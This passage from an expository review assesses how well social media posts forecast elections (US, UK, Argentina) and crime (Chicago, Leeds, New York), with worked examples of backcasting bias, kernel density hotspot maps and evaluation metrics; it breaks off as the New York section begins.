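Even these averages understate the methods' errors, because most of the results behind them are backcasts, made after the outcome was known. Suppose that each research team can build five versions of its method, and that the versions' errors are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 1 and 11 points. A team that picks its version before the vote will miss by 6 points on average, while one that waits for the result and publishes its best version will report an average error of $1 + 10/6 \approx 2.7$ points. Pooling a hundred such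 papers would give a precise estimate of 2.7, but the methods would still miss the next election by 6 points on average. In practice, similarity between a team's versions narrows this gap, and unpublished failures widen it.

This probably affects the methods at the bottom of the table most. A trained model combined with network measures has many more settings to adjust than a simple count, and some models are trained on the polls they are compared with. Better labelling may well explain part of the lead too, but the averages don't show how much each contributes.

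The pool has other weaknesses. One study can contribute many estimates, and the 45 studies of 2019 supplied 310. The list also includes both Gayo-Avello's 2013 review and several of the studies he reviewed, so some results may count twice. Skoric and colleagues note that many studies "predicted" outcomes already known and rarely checked them against other sources.

In *From Digital Data to Electoral Forecasts*, Maruyama and Digiampietri (2026) reviewed 80 studies from 2020 to 2025, more than half of them on the United States or India. They accepted retrospective tests as validation and found that the field still had no standard way to validate predictions.

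### Filling the gaps between state polls

Posts are more likely to be useful when they supplement polls. The strongest case for this is Nick Beauchamp's *Predicting and Interpolating State-Level Polls Using Twitter Textual Data* (2017), which matched state polls from the 2012 presidential campaign with tweets from the same states and fitted a model to estimate poll results from the words in the tweets. The model's estimates followed, to some degree, polls that Beauchamp had kept out of the fitting, and he argued that it could fill in results for days and states that had no polls.

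A change in what people in a state are tweeting might show when support for a candidate shifted between polls. Suppose a candidate polls at 50 percent in a state on 1 September and 46 percent on 1 October, with no polls in between. A straight line between the two polls gives 48 percent on 16 September, but if support fell all at once after a bad debate on the 25th, it was still 50 percent on the 16th.

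This requires much less of Twitter data than forecasting the vote does. Because the polls set the level, a constant bias in who tweets or in how a model interprets the tweets does no harm. According to Skoric and colleagues, Beauchamp criticised many studies for lacking rigorous statistical tests, reasonable benchmarks and held-out data. He ran this kind of test in his own study.

The baseline for this task is a straight-line estimate or the state's latest poll. Both are hard to beat because support in a presidential race often moves by only a few points in months. States also differ far more from one another than any one state changes during a campaign, so a model that recognised Texas from its place names and football teams could estimate Texan polls quite well without detecting any change of opinion. A better test is therefore how well the estimates follow changes within a state.

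Beauchamp's approach also cannot correct errors that the polls share. If every pollster in a state underestimates a candidate by four points, a model trained on those polls will too.

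## Election forecasts tested on a later election or published before the vote

After finding no paper that had predicted a future result, Gayo-Avello recommended in 2012 that anyone who claims to have a method should use it to predict an upcoming election, since there are "elections virtually all the time".

The political scientist Mark Huberty trained a model on the 2010 US House races, then published its predictions every day before the 2012 election (*Multi-cycle forecasting of Congressional elections with social media*, 2013).

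### Trained on 2010, applied to 2012

From 1 September 2010, Huberty searched Twitter daily for the name of every Republican and Democratic candidate. Each search returned at most 1,500 tweets, which was enough for all but a few famous politicians. He kept about 260,000 tweets on 313 districts. One candidate in California shared a name with the sportscaster Stephen Smith, so Huberty used software that groups tweets by topic to find and remove irrelevant ones, such as those about baseball.

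He then replaced each candidate's name with a label for the candidate's party, so that "Congressman" followed by any Democrat's name became the same pair of words in every district. For each race he counted how often every pair of neighbouring words occurred and trained a combination of standard machine-learning algorithms to predict the result from those counts. For 2012 he collected 1.3 million messages on 369 districts and applied the model he had trained on 2010. He released the code in advance.

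| Year and party holding the seat | Races | Model picked the winner (%) | Incumbent won (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, Democratic | 200 | 86 | 69 |
| 2010, Republican | 113 | 99 | 98 |
| 2012, Democratic | 159 | 85 | 90 |
| 2012, Republican | 189 | 90 | 91 |
| 2012, new seats without an incumbent | 21 | 67 | – |

The 2010 rows are a backcast on data that Huberty held out of training. Across both parties' seats, the model was right in 91 percent of the 2010 races and the incumbency rule in 79 percent. The advantage of more than eleven points in this careful held-out test did not carry over to the next election, in 2012, when the model was right in 88 percent of seats with an incumbent and the rule in 91 percent.

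A programming error corrupted the data for the last several days before the 2012 vote and made the model's accuracy appear to collapse. Huberty corrected the error and recalculated the predictions for those days, so the final predictions are reconstructions. The correction improved the model's results, but they were still worse than the incumbency rule's.

Huberty tested which word pairs mattered most to the model by scrambling the counts for one pair at a time and measuring how much worse the predictions became. Many of the most important pairs showed who held the seat, such as "congressman" or "rep" followed by a party label, or "incumbent democrat". Others concerned the issues of 2010, such as health care reform. In effect, the model used the tweets to identify which party held the district, predicted that it would keep the seat, and adjusted that prediction for the topics people were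 discussing. Incumbents kept winning in 2012, so predicting that the party would keep its seat still worked. Huberty concludes that the adjustment for topics had fitted features of a single election.

Training on 2010 data probably made this worse. Democrats lost 31 percent of their seats in that data, compared with 10 percent in 2012. An algorithm trained on such a year will tend to lower its predictions for Democratic incumbents, which makes it more accurate that year and less accurate in an ordinary one.

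Huberty also gave the two older methods a chance. He fitted a line to the 2010 results that combined each party's previous vote with its candidate's share of the mentions:

$$\text{Republican vote share} = 22.0 + 0.62 \times \text{previous share} + 5.39 \times \text{share of mentions}$$

The share of mentions runs from 0 to 1, so a Republican whose share rises from 50 to 80 percent gains $5.39 \times 0.3 \approx 1.6$ points of the predicted vote. The typical error on the data used for fitting was 9.2 points with the mentions and 9.3 without them. In races won by ten points or less, this line correctly predicted 63 percent of the winners in 2010 and 53 percent in 2012, barely better than a coin toss. A version that used a word-list score instead of mentions also predicted the 2012 results no better than past votes did.

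Mentions were partly a proxy for incumbency here, as they had been in DiGrazia and colleagues' data. In 2012 the median Democratic incumbent drew 585 messages over the campaign, and the median Republican challenging a Democratic incumbent drew 164.

Two years later, Huberty (2015) wrote in *Can we vote with our tweet?* that every known method of forecasting elections from social media, in the United States, Germany and elsewhere, had failed when researchers tried it on future elections. He blamed the data more than the algorithms, because the people who post are neither a stable nor a representative sample, and he doubted that this would ever change. By then other researchers had begun to publish forecasts before the vote.

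### Britain in 2015

In *140 Characters to Victory?*, Burnap, Gibson and colleagues (2015) forecast the British general election of 7 May 2015. Their preprint is dated 6 May, but they used tweets collected between 28 November 2014 and 9 March 2015, ending 59 days before the vote. They describe the forecast as a deliberately simple baseline for later work to improve on.

The team collected 13.9 million tweets that named a party or its leader and removed any that contained more than one search term, because their software could not tell which party was being praised or blamed. A word-list program scored the rest from −5 to +5. The team discarded tweets scoring below −1, treated the others as intentions to vote, and added up the scores for each party and its leaders. Three people read a sample of 1,000 tweets to correct for ambiguous words. Only 19.4 percent of the tweets containing "Greens"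 were about the British party, mostly because Australia also has a Greens party.

Britain elects one member of parliament per constituency, so vote shares do not translate directly into seats. The team took the difference between each party's Twitter share and its 2010 national share, and added it to the party's 2010 share in every constituency. They then assigned each seat to the party with the highest projected share.

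| Party | Vote in 2010 (%) | Twitter forecast (%) | Actual vote (%) | Forecast seats | Actual seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 36.1 | 29.3 | 36.8 | 285 | 330 |
| Labour | 29.0 | 28.3 | 30.4 | 306 | 232 |
| UKIP | 3.1 | 23.8 | 12.6 | 5 | 1 |
| Liberal Democrat | 23.0 | 4.4 | 7.9 | 21 | 8 |
| SNP (Scottish National Party) | 1.7 | 9.2 | 4.7 | 9 | 56 |
| Green | 1.0 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 1 | 1 |

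The forecast's mean absolute error for these six parties' vote shares is 5.1 points. Assuming that each party would repeat its 2010 share would have given an error of 5.4 points, even though the Liberal Democrats lost two-thirds of their vote between the two elections. The forecast's seat errors for the six parties add up to 183, compared with 150 for assuming that each party would keep its 2010 seats.

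The final polling averages were also wrong, putting the Conservatives and Labour level at about 34 percent each when the Conservatives won by more than six points. The polling industry commissioned an inquiry. But the polls were close to the result for UKIP and the Liberal Democrats, and their MAE for the same six parties was under 2 points.

The forecast put the SNP's vote share too high and its seat count too low. Scotland cast about 9.5 percent of British votes in 2015, so the forecast national share of 9.2 percent would have required almost every voter in Scotland to choose the SNP. Yet the forecast gave the party only 9 of Scotland's 59 seats, because the method spread the party's gain of 7.5 points evenly across Britain, including places where it had no candidates. Burnap and colleagues explain that they could not tell where support was growing because only about 1 percent of tweets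 carry a precise location. But the SNP stands only in Scotland, so they could have assigned its whole gain there without location data.

Their worked example, Halesowen and Rowley Regis in the West Midlands, has a similar problem. The Liberal Democrats won 14.8 percent there in 2010, so subtracting the national fall of 18.6 points leaves them with −3.8 percent. The example projects that Labour would gain the seat by 35.9 percent to 34.4, but the Conservatives held it.

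According to Burnap and colleagues' review, a 2013 study by Fabio Franch came within 1 point of each of the three main parties' vote shares in the 2010 British election. Its model was fitted to daily YouGov polls, and the study was published three years after the election.

### Tracking the polls in 2016

Before the 2016 US presidential election, three physicists at the City College of New York compared opinion on Twitter with the *New York Times* polling average. A press release of 21 October, *Physicists develop analytics to predict poll trends* (2016), reported that Twitter opinion had a correlation of 0.9 with the average and was 6 to 15 days ahead of it. One of the three, Hernán Makse, suggested that Twitter analytics "performed practically for free" could replace the polling industry.

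One paper made public before the vote predicted polls, not the election. City College of New York (2016) listed it as "Predicting election trends with Twitter". After the vote, a revised version appeared under a more modest title, *Validation of Twitter opinion trends with national polling aggregates*, in which Bovet, Morone and Makse (2016) write that they "do not attempt to predict the outcome of the elections".

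They trained a classifier on nearly a million tweets containing hashtags that openly took a side, such as #ImWithHer for Hillary Clinton, then used it to label 171 million tweets from 11 million users. They counted each user once a day, for whichever side most of the user's tweets that day supported. On an average day, 55 percent of users favoured Clinton and 40 percent favoured Trump.

Those numbers are far from any poll, so the researchers fitted a line between the two series:

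$$\text{Clinton's poll share} = 0.415 + 0.185 \times \text{Clinton's Twitter share}$$

If Clinton's share on Twitter rose from 50 to 60 percent, the line would raise her poll share from 50.8 to 52.6. If every Twitter user backed her, the line would put her at only 60 percent. The polls determined the overall level of her predicted share, and Twitter contributed only the changes, scaled down to less than a fifth of their size.

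The ups and downs did carry information. Bovet and colleagues fitted their whole model on data up to 1 September, then estimated the polling average seven days ahead until election day, with an RMSE of 0.40 points. Extending the polls' recent trend in a straight line gave 1.19, and assuming that the polls would stay at their average level gave 0.83. They did not report a comparison with the simplest alternative, assuming that next week's polling average will equal today's.

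Like Beauchamp's state estimates, this method inherits any error in the polls. Bovet and colleagues found that the number of Clinton supporters tweeting each day varied about twice as much as the number of Trump supporters, and that swings in the Twitter series mostly reflected changes in how many Clinton supporters were tweeting. They suggest that the polls may have had a similar problem and call this a warning signal, but they identified it after the result was known.

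Two other teams compared Twitter with the 2016 result itself. Ceron, Curini and Stefano Iacus described their method in *Using these 4 steps pollsters could use social media data*, published in December 2016 on the political science blog the Monkey Cage. They used the polls from 19 September to 2 October to calibrate two measures, the share of negative comments about Trump and the number of people saying they would vote for Clinton. The measures explained 97 percent of the movement in the polls, but over only fourteen days. From then until the vote, the team based its estimates on tweets alone.

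The method's last estimate put Clinton 1.2 points ahead in the national vote. She won it by 2.1 points, so the estimate was 0.9 points too low, while the final RealClearPolitics polling average of 3.2 was 1.1 points too high. The method gave Clinton a 59 percent chance of becoming president and, like the polls, missed Trump's gains in Wisconsin. The article describes what the analysis "would have predicted" and cites no forecast published before the vote.

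*Election Bias* (2017), also written after the vote, reports less favorable results. Its Twitter measure put Trump at 52.4 percent of the two-party vote, but he won 49.0 percent. The polls it used for comparison underestimated him by 2.0 points. The Twitter measure was almost exactly right in Ohio, Pennsylvania and Minnesota but off by 14 points in California.

### Argentina in 2019

Makse's group next used its method to make a real forecast, in Argentina. The country holds compulsory primaries for all parties on one day. In August 2019 the two main parties each had only one candidate, so the primary served as a trial run for the presidential election in October. Pollsters put the challenger, Alberto Fernández, almost level with the president, Mauricio Macri. Fernández won the primary by 16 points, and the stock market crashed.

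Zhou and Makse published *Artificial intelligence for elections* on 24 October 2019, three days before Argentina's general election. They counted users in two ways. Using only tweets from the last 14 days gave Fernández a lead of about 7 points just before the primary. Classifying each user by everything they had tweeted since March matched his 16-point margin in the primary. They called this cumulative count the best predictor of the election, but they published that judgement after the primary's result was known.

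They then used it to forecast the general election:

| | Forecast (%) | Result (%) | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fernández | 47.5 | 48.2 | 0.7 |
| Macri | 30.9 | 40.3 | 9.4 |
| Others | 21.6 | 11.5 | 10.1 |

The forecast was right about the winner and nearly exact on Fernández's share, but its mean absolute error was 6.7 points, and its 16.6-point lead for him was about twice the real lead of 8 points. Most polls also overstated his lead, putting it at 15 to 20 points.

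The forecast was almost the same as the primary result, in which Fernández had taken about 48 percent and Macri about 32. A cumulative count makes this likely, because someone who had posted 100 tweets for Fernández by August would have had to post more than 100 for Macri to change sides in the data. Zhou and Makse recognized the problem, writing that the measure was "quite static" and slow to register late changes. They got similar results when they started the count in different months, and took this as a sign of stability. The count missed Macri's gain of about eight points between August and October.

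In a later paper, *Why polls fail to predict elections*, Zhou, Serafino and colleagues (2021) give a different account, writing that their model correctly predicted both the primary and the general election. That is true of the winners. But the paper introduces five models, which differ in how they treat undecided users, users whose tweets the classifier could not label, and weighting by census data. The researchers checked these models against results they already had, so the accuracy they report is that of a backcast.

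The same paper has good evidence on why the Argentine polls failed. The researchers had the raw data of one pollster, Elypsis, whose sample contained few people under 30. Elypsis had also questioned 1,900 people before and after the primary. Of those who had said they would vote for Macri, 83 percent said afterwards that they had, compared with 91 percent of those who had said they would vote for Fernández. About 18 percent of all respondents reported a different vote from the one they had announced. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people had hidden their intentions from the pollster, and argue that tweets avoid this problem because nobody is asking a question. The paper also allows that some of these people may have changed their minds. A count of everything a user has posted since March is badly suited to detecting such changes.

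### The United States in 2020 and 2024

For the 2020 presidential election, a team at George Washington University added Twitter data to a conventional model. The university's student newspaper reported on 20 September that the model predicted that Joe Biden would win eight of twelve swing states (The GW Hatchet, *GSPM researchers using Twitter data to predict 2020 general election results*, 2020). The final version of the forecast, PEORIA Project's *PEORIA Presidential Prediction Project* (2020), is dated 2 November, the day before the election.

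The model predicted Trump's share in each swing state from four weeks of state polls, the state's partisan lean, the change in unemployment and the candidates' favourability ratings. Its Twitter variable multiplied Trump's share of the mentions by the change in the share of negative tweets. The team used only negative tweets because it had read tweets itself and found that 83 percent of negative ones indicated opposition to the candidate, whereas only 26 percent of positive ones indicated support. The Twitter variable was not statistically significant in the full model, but the team kept it because it had improved a retrospective forecast of 2016.

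The forecast gave Biden 350 electoral votes to Trump's 188, and Biden won by 306 to 232. The whole difference came from Florida and North Carolina, the same two states that FiveThirtyEight's poll-based forecast got wrong. The model and the polls both had Biden ahead by about 8 points in the national two-party vote, and he won by 4.5.

The ranges around the state forecasts were less accurate than the picks. The PEORIA Project published an interval for each of the twelve states that should have contained Trump's share 80 percent of the time, so about ten of the results should have fallen inside, but only five did. In the other seven states, including Ohio, Iowa and Wisconsin, Trump's share was above the top of the range. The polls also underestimated him that year, and a variable with so little weight in the model could hardly have corrected that error.

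Katarzyna Budzynska and Ewelina Gajewska of the Warsaw University of Technology correctly predicted Trump's 2024 win from Reddit posts, without using polls. They tracked the ratio of trust to distrust in each candidate from week to week. According to the preprint record, they submitted their paper, *Predicting the winner of the US 2024 elections using trust analytics*, on 1 November 2024, four days before the vote. It is less clear whether the public could read it by then, because a copy of the paper is dated 19 November.

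*Matching-LLM* (2024) forecasts elections with language models that simulate voters, not with social media posts, but it shows how a team can settle doubts about whether a forecast came before the vote. The team posted a public version on 3 November 2024, two days before the US election, and another on 11 February 2025, twelve days before Germany's, and anyone can check these dates.

The trust-analytics paper predicted only a winner, so its error can't be compared with that of the polls in points. Final polling averages had Kamala Harris about a point ahead and Trump won by 1.5, so they missed by roughly two and a half points. Cerina's *PoSSUM* missed by about three and a half. The Reddit method picked the winner when most polling averages did not, but a coin toss had an even chance of doing the same, and one election can't show whether the method is better than chance.

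Poll-based methods can also do impressively well on past elections. *Post-2024 U.S. Presidential Election Analysis of Election and Poll Data* (2025) notes that FiveThirtyEight and others who averaged polls got the 2024 result wrong, and reports that a statistical method from 2023 picks the right winner in all 44 states it covers. That analysis appeared a year after the election, so its perfect score is as poor a guide to 2028 as Huberty's held-out test in 2010 was to 2012.

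## How crime forecasts are built from geotagged posts

A crime forecast has to rank thousands of small places by risk, while an election forecast predicts a few numbers for a whole country or state. The baseline a crime forecast must beat is a map of past crime.

### Mapping past crime

Analysts usually draw that map by kernel density estimation (KDE). Every crime raises the score of the places around it, most at the exact spot and less with distance. Gerber calculates the score of a point $p$ as

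$$k(p,h) = \frac{1}{Ph}\sum_{j=1}^{P} K\left(\frac{\lVert p - p_j \rVert}{h}\right)$$

Here $P$ is the number of past crimes of the given type, $p_j$ is the place where crime $j$ happened, and $\lVert p - p_j \rVert$ is the straight-line distance between $p$ and $p_j$. $K$ is the bell-shaped normal curve. The bandwidth $h$ sets how far each crime's contribution to the estimate spreads.

Suppose police recorded three burglaries last month and the bandwidth is 200 metres. Corner X is 200 metres from two of them and 600 metres from the third. Corner Y is the site of the third burglary and lies 600 metres from the other two. The bell curve has a height of 0.399 at zero distance, 0.242 at one bandwidth and 0.004 at three, so the heights add up to 0.488 for X and 0.407 for Y. Dividing both sums by $Ph$ doesn't change their order, so X is rated riskier than Y even though none of the burglaries happened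 there.

With a bandwidth of 100 metres, the order reverses, with 0.108 for X and 0.399 for Y. The result therefore depends heavily on the bandwidth, which Gerber chose with a standard automatic rule. In *The Utility of Hotspot Mapping for Predicting Spatial Patterns of Crime*, Chainey, Tompson and Uhlig (2008) compared KDE with maps that shade census areas, shade grid squares or draw ellipses around clusters, and found that KDE best predicted where later crimes would happen.

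A KDE map still needs a local crime record, and a map of one area can't be used to forecast crime in another. It also doesn't show what people in a place are doing, which Gerber hoped to learn from tweets. Hardly anyone tweets about a crime they plan to commit, but as he told UVA Magazine in *Predicting Crime, 140 Characters at a Time* (2014), people tweet about going to a bar, and crowds in bars are associated with certain crimes.

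### Tweets from a news outlet

Gerber's first attempt, in 2012, used tweets from a local news outlet rather than from ordinary users. He and two colleagues at the University of Virginia, Xiaofeng Wang and Donald Brown, tried to predict hit-and-run incidents in Charlottesville, where the university is located. A program analysed the grammar and meaning of each tweet to extract the events it described. A topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, then reduced these events to a small set of themes. A linear model used the themes to predict future hit-and-runs.

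The model comfortably beat a baseline that spread hit-and-runs evenly over all days, but that baseline is easy to beat. If hit-and-runs are more common on some days of the week and the outlet covers different subjects on those days, the tweets could improve on an even spread by indicating the day of the week.

Gerber later listed the limits of this early work. The team relied on professional journalists, who write tidy sentences that software can process easily, and so ignored hundreds of thousands of other messages. The tweets carried no coordinates, so the team could not study how crime relates to the places people tweet from. The team had tested only two types of crime, hit-and-runs and break-ins, and had not compared its models with hotspot maps. News tweets are also reactive, since an outlet reports a crash after it happens.

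### From tweets to a risk map of Chicago

For the 2014 study, Gerber collected 1,528,184 tweets with GPS coordinates inside Chicago from January to March 2013. He also collected records of all 60,876 crimes that the city's police documented in those months, located to the nearest block. He dropped two of the 27 crime types because they were too rare and applied his forecasting method to each of the remaining 25.

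1. Divide the city into neighbourhoods, which are squares of one kilometre by one kilometre, and join all of a neighbourhood's tweets from the past month into one long document.
2. Run a topic model on these documents. It estimates what share of each neighbourhood's discussion belongs to each topic, and nobody has to define the topics beforehand. In the square around O'Hare Airport, the strongest topic had a share of 0.34 and included the words "flight", "plane", "gate" and "terminal".
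3. Mark every place where a crime of this type happened during the month, and add a grid of points 200 metres apart that are labelled "none". Give each point its KDE score and the topic shares of its neighbourhood.
4. Fit a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that a point belongs to the crime group.
5. Use the fitted model to score the whole city for the next day, average the scores within squares of 200 metres, then move the window forward by one day and repeat.

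The regression has the form

$$\Pr(\text{crime at } p) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 f_1(p) + \dots + \beta_n f_n(p))}}$$

where $f_1$ is the KDE score, $f_2$ to $f_n$ are the topic shares and the $\beta$s are weights that the regression learns. Suppose that the KDE score and the constant together put the sum in the brackets at −3, a probability of 4.7 percent. If a topic with a weight of 2 makes up 34 percent of the discussion nearby, the sum rises by 0.68 to −2.32 and the probability to 8.9 percent. Gerber made the rare crime points count for more during the fitting, so these probabilities are useful for ranking places but are not literal chances of a crime.

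All points in a neighbourhood had the same topic shares, so the first maps had abrupt borders every kilometre. Gerber smoothed them by averaging each point's score with the scores of nearby points, giving closer points more weight.

He tried five numbers of topics, from 100 to 900, and five amounts of smoothing, including none, which made 25 versions for each crime type. Starting with January as the training month, he chose the version that best predicted February's crimes, then tested it once on March. The result is a backcast, but he did not use the March crimes to choose the version.

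### Measuring a crime map

Police can watch only part of a city, so a crime map is useful if many of the next day's crimes happen in a small area it marks as high-risk. Gerber ranked the squares from most to least risky and plotted the share of crimes that fell inside the riskiest 1 percent of the city, the riskiest 2 percent and so on. He calls this a surveillance plot. In his example, the riskiest 20 percent of the area contains about 45 percent of the crimes. A crime counts as "caught" in this kind of test if it happens inside the watched area, whether or not anyone stops it.

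The area under the curve (AUC) sums up the whole plot in one number. If $H(a)$ is the share of crimes caught when police watch a share $a$ of the city, then

$$\text{AUC} = \int_0^1 H(a)\,da$$

A random ranking has an AUC of 0.5 on average, because watching 20 percent of the city would catch 20 percent of the crimes. The example plot has an AUC of 0.71.

Chainey and colleagues proposed another measure, the predictive accuracy index (PAI), which looks at one chosen area instead of the whole curve:

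$$\text{PAI} = \frac{n/N}{a/A}$$

Here $n$ is the number of crimes in the flagged area, $N$ is the number in the whole city, and $a$ and $A$ are the sizes of the flagged area and the city. Suppose a city of 600 square kilometres has 200 burglaries in a month, and police flag 12 square kilometres where 30 of them occur. The flagged area contains 15 percent of the burglaries in 2 percent of the city's area, so the PAI is $15/2 = 7.5$, meaning it has 7.5 times as many burglaries per square kilometre as the city as a whole.

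If they use the same map to flag 120 square kilometres and catch 90 burglaries, three times as many as before, the PAI still falls to $45/20 = 2.25$. A PAI means little without the flagged share of the area, and two maps can be compared only at the same share.

The AUC counts the whole city equally, including the large part that no patrol will reach. In this invented comparison, the new map is clearly better by AUC:

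| Share of city watched (%) | Crimes caught, old map (%) | Crimes caught, new map (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 15 |
| 20 | 45 | 50 |
| 50 | 75 | 83 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Joining these points with straight lines gives an AUC of 0.67 for the old map and 0.71 for the new one. If a police force can watch 5 percent of the city, the area it watches contains 15 percent of crimes with either map, which is a PAI of 3, so the new map helps only a force that can watch much more.

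### What the tweets added

Adding tweets raised the AUC for 19 of the 25 crime types. The table shows the March results for some of them. The last two columns give the point on the curve where tweets helped most.

| Crime type | Crimes in March | AUC, KDE alone | AUC, KDE and tweets | Largest gain in crimes caught (points) | Share of city watched at that point (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 4,776 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 7 | 30 |
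| Battery | 4,355 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 8 | 31 |
| Narcotics | 3,234 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 7 | 11 |
| Criminal damage | 2,255 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 10 | 23 |
| Burglary | 1,223 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 9 | 26 |
| Robbery | 763 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 6 | 9 |
| Arson | 33 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 9 | 2 |
| Kidnapping | 19 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 5 | 9 |
| Gambling | 13 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 23 | 2 |
| Stalking | 11 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 36 | 60 |
| Intimidation | 9 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0 | 1 |

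The median gain among the 19 types that improved was 0.02. The other six were weapons violations (unchanged at 0.77 after rounding), public peace violations (down 0.01), liquor law violations (down 0.05), arson, kidnapping and intimidation.

Gerber names stalking, criminal damage and gambling as the types that gained most. Two of these had only 11 and 13 cases in March, so gambling's gain of 23 points amounts to three crimes. The KDE map for stalking was worse than a random ranking, and adding tweets made it slightly better than random. The four types that lost most also had few crimes, 123 in total out of about 23,500. All eleven types with more than 600 crimes improved. Weighting each type by its number of crimes gives an average gain of about 0.03, which summarizes the results better than the biggest gains or the count of 19 improved types out of 25.

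The gains mostly come too far along the curve to help patrols much. Gerber points out that police can't watch a large part of a city, so the start of the curve matters most. He contrasts narcotics with theft, which have the same peak gain, but at 11 percent of the city for narcotics and 30 percent for theft. For ten of the eleven common crime types, police would have to watch at least 9 percent of Chicago, or more than 50 square kilometres, to get the largest gain. The exception is deceptive practice, which covers fraud and similar offences that patrols can do little about.

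Robbery is one of the more promising cases. Watching the riskiest 9 percent of the city would catch an additional 6 percent of the 763 robberies. That is about 46 in the month, or one or two a day, spread over an area that would take a great many officers to cover. These figures slightly overstate the benefit, because each is the highest point on an uneven curve drawn from the March data. Gerber told the University of Virginia that the next step was to find out whether patrols planned this way would reduce crime.

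Recorded crime also differs from actual crime. The two highest AUCs, with or without tweets, were for prostitution and narcotics. Police record many of these offences because they go looking for them, so a map that predicts them well may partly predict where officers will go.

### Does the gain come from what people wrote?

Gerber's combined model outperformed his KDE map for all the common crime types, on a month of data he had not used for tuning. This is good evidence that the combined model was better, but weaker evidence that the content of tweets was responsible, because the two models differed in other ways.

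Only the Twitter model received the extra smoothing. Gerber chose the amount using the February data, while the KDE map kept its automatic bandwidth. Some of the gain may therefore come from spreading risk more widely, which he could also have done with the KDE map without using tweets.

The number of topics is another problem. Chicago covers about 600 square kilometres, so it has about 600 neighbourhoods. Nine of the twelve crime types with the largest gains used 700 or 900 topics. A regression with more topic weights than neighbourhoods can, in principle, fit a separate level of risk to each neighbourhood, regardless of what its residents tweet about. The topics would then act as labels for places, and the information about risk would come from the same crime records as the KDE map. The software penalises large weights, which reduces this effect but may not remove it. Gerber doesn't report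 one possible check, which is to shuffle the topic shares among the neighbourhoods before fitting the model. If the gain remained after shuffling, the words could not have caused it.

The topics he prints look like labels for places. For criminal damage, one topic with a large positive weight contains "center", "united", "blackhawks" and "bulls", which point to the United Center, where Chicago's basketball and ice hockey teams play. A topic that lowers the predicted risk of theft contains the names of the city's aquarium and planetarium. One that raises the predicted risk of prostitution includes "ukrainian" and "village", which match the name of a Chicago neighbourhood, Ukrainian Village.

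Gerber suggests that rowdy fans may damage property after a game, though he says his methods don't explain why a topic and a crime go together. His model can pick up from tweets that a neighbourhood has an arena, but it could hardly detect a particular game because it pools 31 days of tweets. One evening's messages are diluted by a month of others, and topic shares barely change from one day to the next. He acknowledges that the model doesn't properly handle trends, delays or regular cycles.

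### Tweets as a count of people

*Twitter-aided decision making*, a 2022 review, notes that tweets suit crime forecasting because tweets and crimes both concentrate where the population is dense. This suggests that tweets may improve forecasts by showing where people are, and that what those people write may matter little or not at all.

Malleson and Andresen (2014), in *The impact of using social media data in crime rate calculations*, compared two ways of calculating the risk of violent crime in Leeds, in northern England. The usual way divides the number of crimes by the number of residents, which is misleading in a city centre, where few people live but many work, shop and drink. The other way replaced residents with 1,955,655 geotagged tweets from June 2011 to April 2013, after accounts that did not belong to individual people, such as weather services, were deleted. The crimes were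 the 10,625 violent offences that police recorded in Leeds in 2011.

One of their two methods draws circles all over the map and calculates how many crimes each would contain if crime were proportional to population. Leeds had about 757,000 residents and 14 violent crimes per thousand residents, so a hypothetical circle in the centre with 3,000 residents would be expected to have 42. The city also had 5.4 violent crimes per thousand tweets, so if 60,000 of the tweets came from that circle, the expected number would be about 325. If police recorded 330 crimes there, the circle would be an extreme hotspot relative to its residents but ordinary relative to its tweets.

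In Leeds, the city centre was a statistically significant hotspot when the researchers divided crime counts by the number of residents. When they divided by the number of tweets instead, the hotspot disappeared under one method, and under the other the centre had only marginally more crime than expected. Some poorer neighbourhoods near the centre remained hotspots under both calculations.

Malleson and Andresen recognise that tweets give only a rough count of people, because few tweets carry coordinates and heavy users are counted many times. If people in poor neighbourhoods tweet less, dividing crimes by tweets will exaggerate the crime rate there. The crime data were also incomplete, because police in England and Wales learned of only 44 percent of violent crimes.

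They argue that prevention based on rates per resident may waste public money. For patrols, this doesn't quite follow. The centre of Leeds still had many violent crimes, so a police force that wants to be near as many crimes as possible should still go there. Dividing crimes by tweets instead estimates how risky the centre is for each person in it.

Crowds also move during the day, which neither a census nor a month of crime records shows well. In *Using Social Media to Measure Temporal Ambient Population*, Hipp and colleagues used eight months of geotagged tweets to estimate how many people were present at different times in 97,428 blocks in Southern California. Their estimates helped explain how much crime each block had in each two-hour period. The study was designed to explain crime levels, so it doesn't show how much the tweets would improve a forecast that already used past crime at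 the same hour. But it suggests they could help most in places that are empty at noon and crowded at midnight.

Which people a forecast should count depends on the crime. Someone at home can deter a burglar, while a robber needs people on the street. Kounadi, Ristea and colleagues (2017), in *Population at risk*, therefore used tweets to build population models for burglaries and robberies. Tucker, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Who 'Tweets' Where and When*, divided the Twitter users on each block into local residents, commuters and tourists, and examined whether the mix was associated with public violence and private conflict. They analysed days and nights separately, and did the same for weekdays and weekends.

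This doesn't settle what happened in Chicago, because Gerber's model did not include the number of tweets. It used each topic's share of a neighbourhood's discussion, so a square with 100 tweets and one with 100,000 would look the same if the mix of topics was the same. Crowd size could enter the model only indirectly, through topics typical of busy places such as airports and arenas.

A direct test would compare three models: one using only past crime, one that adds the number of people tweeting in each square at each hour, and one that also adds the topics of their tweets. If the count produced the whole gain in accuracy, forecasters would not need to analyze what the tweets say, and police could use other counts of people, such as ticket data from buses and trains.

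## What tests of crime forecasts from posts have found

Vomfell and colleagues ran part of that test in New York. They counted tweets without analysing their content, and compared how much these counts improved crime forecasts with the improvement from two other signs of where people go: taxi trips and venues listed on the recommendation app Foursquare.

### Tweets, taxi trips and venues in New York

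The team predicted how many violent crimes and how many property crimes would occur each week in each census tract, an area of a few thousand residents. Their data ran from June to November 2015. They used the first 24 weeks to build the models and the last two to test them. The baseline models used only census data, such as the number of residents, their ethnicity and median age, and the share of vacant homes.

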